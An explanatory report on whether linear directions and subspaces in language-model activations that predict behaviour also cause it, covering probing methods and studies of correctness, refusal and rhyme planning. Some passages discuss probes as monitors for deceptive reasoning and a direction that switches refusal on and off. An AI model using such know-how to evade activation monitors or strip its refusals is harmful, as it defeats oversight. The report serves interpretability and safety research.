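# Whether linear subspaces of language model activations capture the behaviour they predict

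## What does it mean to read behaviour from a model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In doing so, it produces millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with the model's weights can record. For about a decade, researchers have searched these numbers for simple patterns. A weighted sum of them often predicts whether a film review is favourable, whether a claim is true, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. It is less clear whether the sum measures something the model computes with or something that only varies along with the real cause.

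### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all these models are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses a table to convert each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

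Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two kinds of component that do the adding. Attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions and write it into the current one. A feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. If h₍ℓ₎ stands for the residual stream after layer ℓ, then

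h₍ℓ₎ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

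The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per position at each layer. A 100-token prompt therefore produces about 13 million residual-stream numbers. Researchers often look only at the last position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input, and the model uses the scores there to choose the next token.

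### Units, directions and projections

In this report, an activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position. Each number is a unit. Early work studied units one at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust single units. In a purely linear network, one can rotate an intermediate vector and undo the rotation in the next matrix, which changes every coordinate without changing the output. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold inside an MLP, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is more reason to expect individual MLP neurons to be meaningful. No such function acts on the residual stream, so in theory its coordinates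 should be arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they are not entirely arbitrary, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises its updates coordinate by coordinate.

So researchers look at combinations of units. A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations, and an activation's score on it is a dot product. Take an activation of three numbers, (2, 1, 5), and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score is

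2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2.

Multiplying the direction by this score gives the projection, (1.2, 1.6, 0), which is the part of the activation that lies along the direction. The remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 5), has a score of zero on the direction, so the direction misses any information the remainder contains.

A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a small number of directions. The direction above and (0, 0, 1) together span a plane, which is a subspace of dimension two. The projection of (2, 1, 5) onto that plane is (1.2, 1.6, 5). In a real model, the subspace might have a handful of dimensions out of several thousand. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation values whose weights a researcher has fitted to labelled examples.

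### What a probe predicts

Labels such as a text's language or a review's sentiment come from the text itself, so a probe trained on them predicts a property of the input.

A probe's labels can also come from an encyclopaedia. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fed Llama 2-7b the names of 29,503 songs, films and books and of 17,381 places in the United States, and fitted probes for release dates and map coordinates. The string "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" contains no year, so these probes, like probes for truth, predict a property of the world that the model must have learned in training.

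Predicting behaviour in the strict sense requires running the model and recording what it does. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), researchers recorded the activations on the prompt, let the model answer, and noted whether it complied or abstained, or whether it kept to the required format. They then trained a probe, a classifier that predicts the behaviour from the activations. The probes failed on behaviours that can't be identified without knowledge external to the model. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) lists other targets from the literature, including whether a model will hallucinate and which final answer a reasoning model will reach, well before that answer appears in its text.

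People easily confuse these kinds of prediction, which leads to mistakes. A model instructed to play a liar may assert a claim that its activations represent as false, so even a perfect truth probe would mispredict its behaviour. Conversely, if a model refuses nearly every request that mentions explosives, a probe for the topic "explosives" will look like an excellent refusal probe, but it will fail when the model answers a chemistry student's question about explosives.

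### Three claims about a subspace

Even a probe with honest behavioural labels leaves most of the question open, because three different claims are in play:

1. The subspace predicts the behaviour. Scores on it tell an observer what the model will do.
2. Changing the subspace changes the behaviour. If someone edits that part of the activation while the model runs, the output comes out differently.
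3. The model uses the subspace on ordinary inputs. Later layers read the information there when they produce the behaviour, with nobody intervening.

A hypothetical network with three units illustrates the difference between predicting behaviour and causing it. Its input x is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and its activation is (x, x, 0). Its output is the first unit plus twice the third. The network refuses if the output is positive and complies if it is negative, so on ordinary inputs it refuses every harmful request and complies with every harmless one.

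| Direction | Score on harmful / harmless requests | Output on a harmless request (normally −1) after adding twice the direction | Carries x to the output on ordinary inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +1 / −1 | +1, refuses | yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | +1 / −1 | −1, complies | no |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 / 0 | +3, refuses | no |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 / −0.6 | +2.2, refuses | no |

The second unit predicts refusal perfectly, but editing it doesn't change the behaviour, because its output weight is zero. The third unit is zero on every request, so it predicts nothing and the network never uses it, but changing its value flips the behaviour.

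The direction in the bottom row combines a unit that predicts refusal but has no effect on it with a unit that can cause refusal but is normally inactive. The direction predicts refusal without error, and adding it to the activations produces refusal. An experimenter who ran only these two tests would conclude that it is the network's refusal direction, but refusal actually depends on the first unit, on which this direction has no weight.

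Real models show at least the first of these gaps. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete rhyming couplets and trained linear probes on the activation at the line break, before the second line began. In the larger models, the probes could predict the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens later on average. To test whether the models used this information to plan the rhyme, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. The swap had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Of all the models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples (with a wide interval, 48% to 78%).

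Ma and Rui suggest one possible explanation: attention copies information from the rhyme word to the line break, but no later computation reads it there. The original rhyme word stays in place during the swap, so the safest conclusion is that these models do not depend on the copy at the line break, although some layer may still read it.

Prediction and control can also change separately as models grow. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told two sizes of Llama-3.1 that they loved a certain number and then asked for their favourite animal. Velmurugan measured readability by applying the model's own unembedding to activations from intermediate layers, and control by copying an activation from one prompt's run into another's. Halfway through the layers, the copied activation had almost no effect on the answer in the 8-billion-parameter model (a coefficient of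 0.04, where 1 would be full control) but a strong effect in the 70-billion-parameter model (0.77). Readability across depth was about the same in both, at 0.26 and 0.27 on a summary scale.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis connects predictive directions to the model's own workings. In its popular wording, which comes from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Their paper, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), reports no consensus on what the phrase means, as does *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026).

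The modest form of the hypothesis is that a property can be read linearly, meaning that some weighted sum of the activation predicts it. The strong form is that the model stores the property as a direction and uses that direction to produce its output. A good probe establishes the modest form for one property in one place, but the strong form requires the third claim. Many papers, including *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), instead use "weak" and "strong" to distinguish the claim that some properties are linear from the claim that all of them are.

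Even the modest form can fail for reasons that are easy to miss. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one labelling into the other, so the activations already contained the information that the first probes failed to read. Relabelling doesn't help with some other properties, because the model represents them along a curve. Days of the week, for instance, form a circle.

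Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, layer, property and data, and to state whether it concerns how a representation forms or how it is used. This is an improvement. But they test for use by checking whether intervening on the representation produces the matching change in behaviour. The bottom row of the table passes this test, because moving the score from −0.6 to +0.6 makes the invented network refuse a harmless request. Their test for use therefore covers the second claim, but they assume the third.

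A network that stores a property as a direction adds a vector to its activation when the property is present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes this vector from the one that reads the property back out. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) for texts about cats and (1, 1) for happy texts. The vector (1, −1) reads cats perfectly, since its dot product is 1 with the first and 0 with the second. But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds the cat vector twice and subtracts the happiness vector once. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that reading vectors and added vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, which transform differently when the coordinates change and look alike only because a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

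Reading properties linearly can also require more units than decoding them nonlinearly. Garg and colleagues note that when k of m possible properties are present at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of units that grows like k·log(m/k). They prove that for linear probes, the number must grow nearly with the square of k. A network can therefore store properties as sums of vectors without all of them being linearly readable.

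There is still a decent argument for expecting it. Each layer begins with a linear operation, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored property in a single step, as Elhage and colleagues observed. People who work on AI safety also have practical reasons to hope the strong form is true. If the score along one direction controlled whether a model deceived, a monitor could track that score during every conversation, and an engineer could lower it when it rose.

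Early warning and correction need different evidence. An early-warning system needs only the first claim, as long as new inputs resemble those used to fit the probe. It becomes unreliable when the inputs change and the correlate it detects no longer tracks the cause. Barez and colleagues therefore hold that when a probe detects deceptive reasoning, researchers still need interventions to check whether it was a false alarm. Correction needs at least the second claim, and even success there does not prove that the engineer has found every structure involved. Barez and colleagues caution that the best-known example, a single direction that turns refusal on and off, may be only one of several structures through which a model represents refusal.

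## How is a predictive direction or subspace found?

To look for a direction, a researcher collects an activation and a label for each text, such as 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied. The researcher fits a direction on some of the texts and checks it on the others. Methods that use the labels are called supervised, unlike principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only the activations and finds the directions along which they vary most.

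### The mean difference

The simplest supervised method averages the activations labelled 1, averages those labelled 0, and subtracts:

Δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

Dividing the mean difference Δ by its length gives a direction without any tuning. The well-known refusal direction is a mean difference, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

Δ includes anything that differs on average between the two groups of texts, whether or not the researcher intended it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared true and false statements about which country a city is in. LLaMA-2-70B tended to give the true statements higher log probabilities, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and log probability. A mean difference from these statements may therefore reflect both truth and text probability.

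They addressed this by adding negated statements, for which the correlation was −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France. Pooling the two sets cancels part of the plausibility difference. Probes trained on the pooled set did better on other datasets, though the improvement was mostly on other negated statements.

### The Fisher discriminant

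The mean difference also takes no account of how widely activations spread within each group. If they spread widely along Δ, the scores of the two groups overlap even when their averages are far apart. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this with the within-class covariance matrix Σ. To compute Σ, the researcher subtracts from each activation the mean of its own class, then averages the products of these deviations for every pair of units. The diagonal entries are the variances of single units, and the other entries record how pairs of units vary together. The discriminant is

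w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

Of all weightings, this one gives the largest squared gap between the classes' mean scores relative to the variance of scores within a class.

Suppose an activation has two units. The first averages 1 higher when the model refuses, and the second has the same average either way, so Δ = (1, 0). Within each class, each unit has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Its inverse is 1/0.36 times a matrix with ones on the diagonal and −0.8 off it. Multiplying this inverse by Δ gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the mean difference.

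AUROC measures the gain from this rotation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliance, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the difference between the mean scores divided by that standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

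| Weights | Gap between mean scores | Standard deviation within a class | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), mean difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| (0, 1), second unit alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, −0.8), Fisher discriminant | 1 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.88 |

The second unit does not separate the classes by itself, yet the discriminant gives it nearly as much weight as the first. If both units also respond to prompt length, the second unit provides an estimate of how much of the first unit's value comes from length, and subtracting 0.8 times the second unit removes most of that contribution. The variance of the score falls from 1 to 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36, while the gap between the class means stays at 1. When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

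### Logistic probes

Most of the linear probes in the literature are logistic regressions. A logistic probe converts a weighted sum into a probability,

P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the activation and b a constant. A computer then adjusts w and b step by step to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Examples that the current weights already classify with confidence have little influence on the next step, so the hard cases near the boundary largely determine the result.

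Logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant often give the same direction. *Semi-supervised Logistic Learning Based on Exponential Tilt Mixture Models* (2019) explains that, by Bayes' rule, the logistic formula is equivalent to assuming that the log ratio of the two class densities is a linear function of h. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance satisfy this assumption, with weights Σ⁻¹Δ. With unlimited data, a logistic probe on the two-unit example would therefore also point along (1, −0.8).

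Marks and Tegmark regard this as a shortcoming. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which avoids interference from the other feature. In the two-unit example, the shared variation runs along (1, 1) and the discriminant, (1, −0.8), is at 84 degrees to it, so the shared variation hardly affects the score. This helps prediction, but the discriminant gives the wrong answer to a researcher who wants to know how the activation changes when the model refuses.

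### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers encountered the same problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from recordings, from a pattern, how strongly the signal appears in each recording channel. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The filter (1, −1) recovers the brain signal perfectly by subtracting the second channel from the first. A surgeon who took large weights to mark the signal's source might cut at the second channel, which contains no brain signal. In another example, the channel without class information gets twice the weight of the informative one.

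For a single score s = w·h, the pattern is the covariance of each unit with the score, divided by the variance of the score:

a = Σₕw / Var(s).

Here Σₕ is the covariance of all activations pooled together, so it includes the difference between the classes. In the two-unit example, with equally many refusals and compliances, pooling raises the variance of the first unit from 1 to 1.25 and changes nothing else. With w = (1, −0.8),

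Σₕw = (1.25 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.61, 0).

The variance of the score is also 0.61, so the pattern is (1, 0). On average, when the score goes up by 1, the first unit goes up by 1 and the second doesn't change.

That is the mean difference again. Sadeghi and Becker show that the pattern of a Fisher discriminant is always proportional to Δ, so anyone with the labelled activations could compute the mean difference directly. The formula is more useful when the weights come from another procedure or when there are several scores. With several scores, Haufe and colleagues put the filters in the columns of a matrix W and compute A = ΣₕWΣₛ⁻¹, where Σₛ is the covariance of the scores. Filter and pattern point the same way if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in practice.

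The reading vector and the added vector for cats in the previous section are also a filter and a pattern, but that pattern was known from how the network was built. A pattern estimated from data describes only correlations. For example, in the invented network whose activation is (x, x, 0), every probe that predicts refusal has a pattern proportional to (1, 1, 0). The formula correctly gives zero weight to the third unit, which carries no signal, but it gives the second unit as much weight as the first, even though the second has no effect on the output.

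### More dimensions than examples

So far we have assumed that the covariance matrix has an inverse, but with real models it often doesn't, because researchers tend to have fewer labelled examples than the activation has units. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 units, at least 3,096 independent directions are perpendicular to every training activation, and adding any of them to a probe's weights doesn't change its scores on the training examples. If the 1,000 activations are also linearly independent, a probe can fit any labels exactly, even ones assigned by coin flips, so perfect accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that it has found a real pattern.

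Regularisation narrows the choice. For the discriminant, this means adding a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ.

A very large λ gives the mean difference. When examples are scarce and λ shrinks towards zero, w approaches the part of Δ along which the training examples within each class do not vary. All the training refusals then get one score and all the training compliances another, but the scores of new examples will vary within each class. In the two-unit example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from the mean difference and has an AUROC of 0.84.

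Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with labels for whether an answer was true and whether a review was positive. In all six combinations of model and label, prediction was best when λ was close to the average within-class variance of a unit. With λ near that value, AUROC on held-out texts was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. Correcting for shared variation evidently improves prediction a great deal in real activations. For steering, however, directions closer to the mean difference worked better.

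A logistic probe needs regularisation too. When some weights separate the training classes perfectly, making them larger always improves the fit, so no finite optimum exists. The direction drifts towards that of the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Researchers usually stop the weights from growing by penalising the squared length of w. This penalty also removes any component of w perpendicular to all the training activations, since such a component would lengthen w without improving the fit.

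The published direction thus depends partly on the regularisation penalty. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which studies directions for concepts in neural networks, found that filter weights were sensitive to the strength of this penalty and to the random seed, particularly when data were scarce.

Collecting more data does not always identify a single direction. In the (x, x, 0) network, the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) give the same score on every ordinary input, so more such prompts would not help us choose between them. Real activations are noisier, but when they contain near-copies of the same information, very different directions can predict almost equally well.

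### From one direction to a subspace

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label always produces one direction, so finding a single direction is not evidence that the model represents the property in one dimension. The number of dimensions is informative when there are many labels or several numerical targets. Barez and colleagues write the general linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where g converts scores into predictions. With 45 labels, W has 45 rows, which may point in up to 45 different directions.

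A rank-constrained probe limits the number of directions it can use by replacing the weight matrix W with a product CP, where P has only r rows. P compresses the activation into r numbers, and C computes all the label scores from them. The rows of P span the subspace. Only the subspace is meaningful, because mixing the rows of P and undoing the mixing in C leaves every prediction unchanged.

For numerical targets, the corresponding method is reduced-rank regression. With the activations as rows of H and the targets as rows of Y, both centred on zero, it looks for coefficients B that minimise ‖Y − HB‖² while B has rank at most r. When ordinary least squares has a unique solution, the calculation takes three steps:

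1. Fit an ordinary regression B₀ without the rank limit and compute its predictions HB₀.
2. Apply PCA to these predictions and put the r leading directions into the columns of a matrix V.
3. Set B = B₀VVᵀ. The columns of B₀V span the subspace of activation space.

The PCA here runs on predicted targets, so the subspace excludes any activation dimension that doesn't help predict the targets, even one with very high variance.

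Researchers need held-out data to choose r, because the fit to the training set never gets worse as dimensions are added. They usually fit a probe for each r on the training set, score each probe on a validation set, and choose the smallest r whose score is close enough to the best. They then report the accuracy on a test set that played no part in the choice. The threshold for "close enough" is a convention, such as a fixed margin or one standard error of the best score. Sadeghi and Becker use one standard error to decide which values of λ count as equally good.

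Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, applied this idea to two earlier language models, ELMo and BERT, whose activations have 1,024 and 768 units. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech (45 tags), the grammatical relation between two linked words (45 labels), and which word each word depends on. For each task they tried every dimension from 1 to 32, then powers of two, and kept the smallest with accuracy within 0.05 of the best. As a control, they assigned arbitrary labels to words and repeated the search. These are the results for layer 4 of BERT:

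| Task | Real labels: dimensions (accuracy) | Arbitrary labels: dimensions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 6 (0.88) | 128 (0.80) |
| Grammatical relation | 5 (0.90) | 256 (0.38) |
| Which word it depends on | 13 (0.77) | 10 (0.79) |

Across all layers of both models, part of speech needed 4 to 10 dimensions and grammatical relations 3 to 6. The controls for these two tasks needed far more in nearly every case, so an arbitrary set of 45 labels would not usually give such low numbers. The bottom row does not show this gap, so its 13 dimensions for real dependencies provide little evidence about grammar. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that its control task, which has only three distinct labels, was too easy.

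Hernandez and Andreas also departed from CP by adding a small nonlinear network to their probes after the linear compression. A nonlinear readout can in principle separate many tags along a single line, so these counts may be lower than a linear probe would need. When they used a linear readout instead, accuracy generally fell slightly.

A subspace with few dimensions can still depend on many neurons. In a greedy search that removed units one at a time, always dropping the one that reduced accuracy least, part-of-speech probes on BERT needed up to 512 of the 768 units to stay near their best accuracy. The search could have missed a smaller set, so 512 is an upper bound on the number needed.

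### Predicting activations from features

One can also run the regression backwards. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call this an encoding probe, a term from neuroscience. Instead of predicting a feature from the activation, it predicts the activation from many features at once:

h ≈ b + a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₖyₖ.

With a single 0-or-1 feature and no regularisation, the least-squares solution for a₁ is the mean difference. With several features, each vector aᵢ estimates how the activation changes with feature i while the others stay fixed. For example, a researcher who could measure plausibility could include it as a feature alongside truth and separate their effects, as far as the data allow.

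Shen and colleagues use the method mainly to compare features. They fit a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and record the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the features do not predict. Then they drop one group of features and fit again. The increase in unexplained variance is that group's contribution beyond the rest.

The accuracies of ordinary probes don't show which of two features contributes more to the activations, because the tasks can differ in difficulty and in the number of labels. In the speech model wav2vec2, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The encoding probe, which measures both contributions on one scale, found that sounds contributed more than speaker identity. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, the other features, including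 speech sounds, explained almost none of the variance in its top layers on their own. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers with accuracy well above chance.

The method also helps separate correlated features. Many words almost always belong to one part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe might be detecting word identity instead. In BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing the syntactic features raised the unexplained variance even when word vectors stayed in the regression. Syntax therefore contributed something beyond the word vectors, though less than the words did.

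Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings need some care, because a group's contribution depends on how many numbers describe it and in how much detail. The regression also controls only for the features included in it. The method is purely observational, so later layers may still use a feature that accounts for a tiny share of the variance.

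## How well do a few dimensions predict what a model does?

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many dimensions a probe needs to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Its ICLR 2026 abstract covers nine models from five families. It reports a signal in 3 to 8 dimensions, an AUROC of 0.90, and no improvement from any nonlinear classifier over a linear one. The current version covers 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports a range of 2 to 8 dimensions.

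The main dataset is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues fed a model a question and one of its answers, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and labelled the activation by whether the answer was correct. They never split a question's answers between the training and test data. The model never chose an answer itself, so these probes predict whether a supplied answer is correct, not how the model behaves.

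### Counting the dimensions

Cho and colleagues found the subspace with partial least squares (PLS), which adds directions one at a time and chooses each for its covariance with the label. In all 11 models, a single dimension gave an AUROC within 0.07 of that model's best. On GPT-2, the smallest model, AUROC rose from 0.72 with one dimension to 0.76 with three, then fell to 0.62 with 32. On Qwen2.5-14B, the largest, AUROC was 0.93 with one dimension, 0.95 with two and 0.94 with 32.

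Cho and colleagues take the decline at higher dimensions as evidence that correctness occupies only a few dimensions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the label is yes-or-no and the probe reads a single direction however many dimensions PLS keeps. With one dimension, that direction is the mean difference (after rescaling each unit), and as dimensions are added it approaches the ordinary least squares solution, which overfits when labels are scarce. The number of dimensions therefore acts much like the regularisation constant λ in the previous section, and the best number probably depends on how many labelled examples are available. On GPT-2, a regularised probe on all 768 units reached 0.80, so the best three dimensions missed some of the information a linear probe could use.

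The result about nonlinear classifiers is also narrower than the abstract suggests. Cho and colleagues ran them inside an eight-dimensional subspace chosen by a linear method, so the classifiers could not detect curved structure outside it. Within that subspace, the two classes differ mainly in their averages, and assigning an activation to the nearer average works about as well as training a probe. This rule needs few labels. With 25 labels on GPT-2, it reached an AUROC of 0.69, which the paper reports as 90% of the full-data score. If both scores are measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, the figure is closer to 70%.

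Cho and colleagues also added multiples of the direction to the activations while models answered TruthfulQA questions, to test whether it affects behaviour. The ICLR abstract reports that this changed error rates by 10.9 percentage points and that random directions had no effect. In the current version, the change for Qwen2-7B is 9.1 points, from an error rate of 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other, while random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one point. This supports the claim that moving activations along the direction changes behaviour, but the effect is modest, since the model still got more than half the questions wrong at its lowest error rate.

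Two further experiments are more about the probe than the model. In one, erasing the direction reduced detection to chance. In the other, swapping a learned subspace between correct and incorrect examples worked best with one to five dimensions, but success was measured by predicted correctness, not by the model's own answers.

### Separable prompts

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, also studied 11 models, from GPT-2 to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral. They fed each model abstracts of scientific papers on six subjects and took the activation at the last token. For each of the 15 pairs of subjects, they looked for a hyperplane (a flat boundary) that separated the two sets of activations. In the later layers, most pairs separated perfectly. The usual exception was computer science and electrical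 engineering, which share much of their vocabulary. The other pairs stayed mostly separable even with many of the specialised words masked.

They found the same with prompts related to alignment. The model's activations for a question were separable from those for the same question with a sentence asking it to think step by step. Activations for harmful requests were separable from those for benign ones, as were activations for plain requests from those for requests disguised as, for example, a fictional scenario.

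All these labels describe inputs, since the subject of an abstract, the presence of an instruction and the intent of a request are fixed before the model runs. A text search could detect the step-by-step instruction as well as any probe. Saglam and colleagues report high refusal rates, but these come from a test of a separate neural network that screens prompts by their activations. The test counts every prompt that network blocks as a refusal, so the rates measure how well the network classifies prompts, not what the language model would have done.

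### Predicting the model's own answers

Other studies do take their labels from the model's own behaviour. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) recorded the activation at the last token of a question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. For each of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers on trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to five other datasets.

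They compared this direction with two alternatives. One was a text-only classifier, which received a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. It could learn which questions the tested model tends to get wrong, but it had no access to that model's activations. The other was the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the tested model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six tested models.

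| Questions | Direction | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

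On held-out trivia questions, the text-only classifier beat the direction in five of the six models, so the trivia results alone give little reason to think the activations contain more information than the question itself. On new data about birth years, cities and simple sums, the direction beat the text-only classifier in every model. On GSM8K, no method did much better than guessing. Stated confidence was usually a poor predictor, but for Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums it scored 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

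The direction may partly predict whether the model abstains. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and questions that got this reply tended to have even lower scores than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on maths and programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.79 over three maths datasets, compared with 0.68 for a text-only classifier based on word frequencies and 0.67 for question length alone. But word frequencies slightly outperformed the probe for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on programming problems (0.83 against 0.81), and question length outperformed it for Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths (0.73 against 0.68).

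Prediction became harder when a model reasoned for longer before answering. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the success rate from 87% to 92% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear probe scored 0.76 at high effort, and Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the information is still present but in a form that a linear probe misses. The evidence for this is weak, because at medium effort the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one (0.67 against 0.70). The drop may also occur because longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided when the probe reads the activation.

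### What a score has to beat

A probe's score needs a baseline. One option is to train the probe again on shuffled labels, after which it should score about 0.5 on held-out data. A consistently higher score points to a fault in the procedure, such as picking the best of 80 layers by their test scores. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the probe will fit its training set perfectly even with shuffled labels, which is why Saglam and colleagues dropped two subjects with fewer than 4,000 abstracts.

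A probe can succeed by recognising individual words and memorising a label for each. Shuffling the labels does not detect this, because it gives the same word different labels in different places. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on a control task only by memorising, so the gap between its real score and its control score shows how much memorisation fails to explain. The arbitrary part-of-speech labels in Hernandez and Andreas's experiments worked this way. A probe for behaviour can similarly recognise question templates and predict failure from each template's failure rate. To test for this, one could give each topic or template an arbitrary label.

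*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with random directions that have matching statistics, and with simple rules that use only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

A baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities tests whether predicting behaviour requires the activations at all. The ICLR abstract reports scores of 0.80 to 0.97 for internal probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for output-based methods, and concludes that the correctness signal "exists internally but is not expressed in outputs". The output-based methods include P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true when asked, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers.

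In the current version, Cho and colleagues withdraw most of that conclusion and say they do not claim that internal signals are better in general. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about the same as the internal method's 0.91 to 0.97. The large gap appeared only on TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to draw out confident mistakes.

### Transfer to new data

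Many probes that score well on the dataset they were trained on do much worse on others. Cho and colleagues' probes, trained on TruthfulQA, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, which means they tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did contain information about correctness, but along a direction about 85 degrees from the TruthfulQA one.

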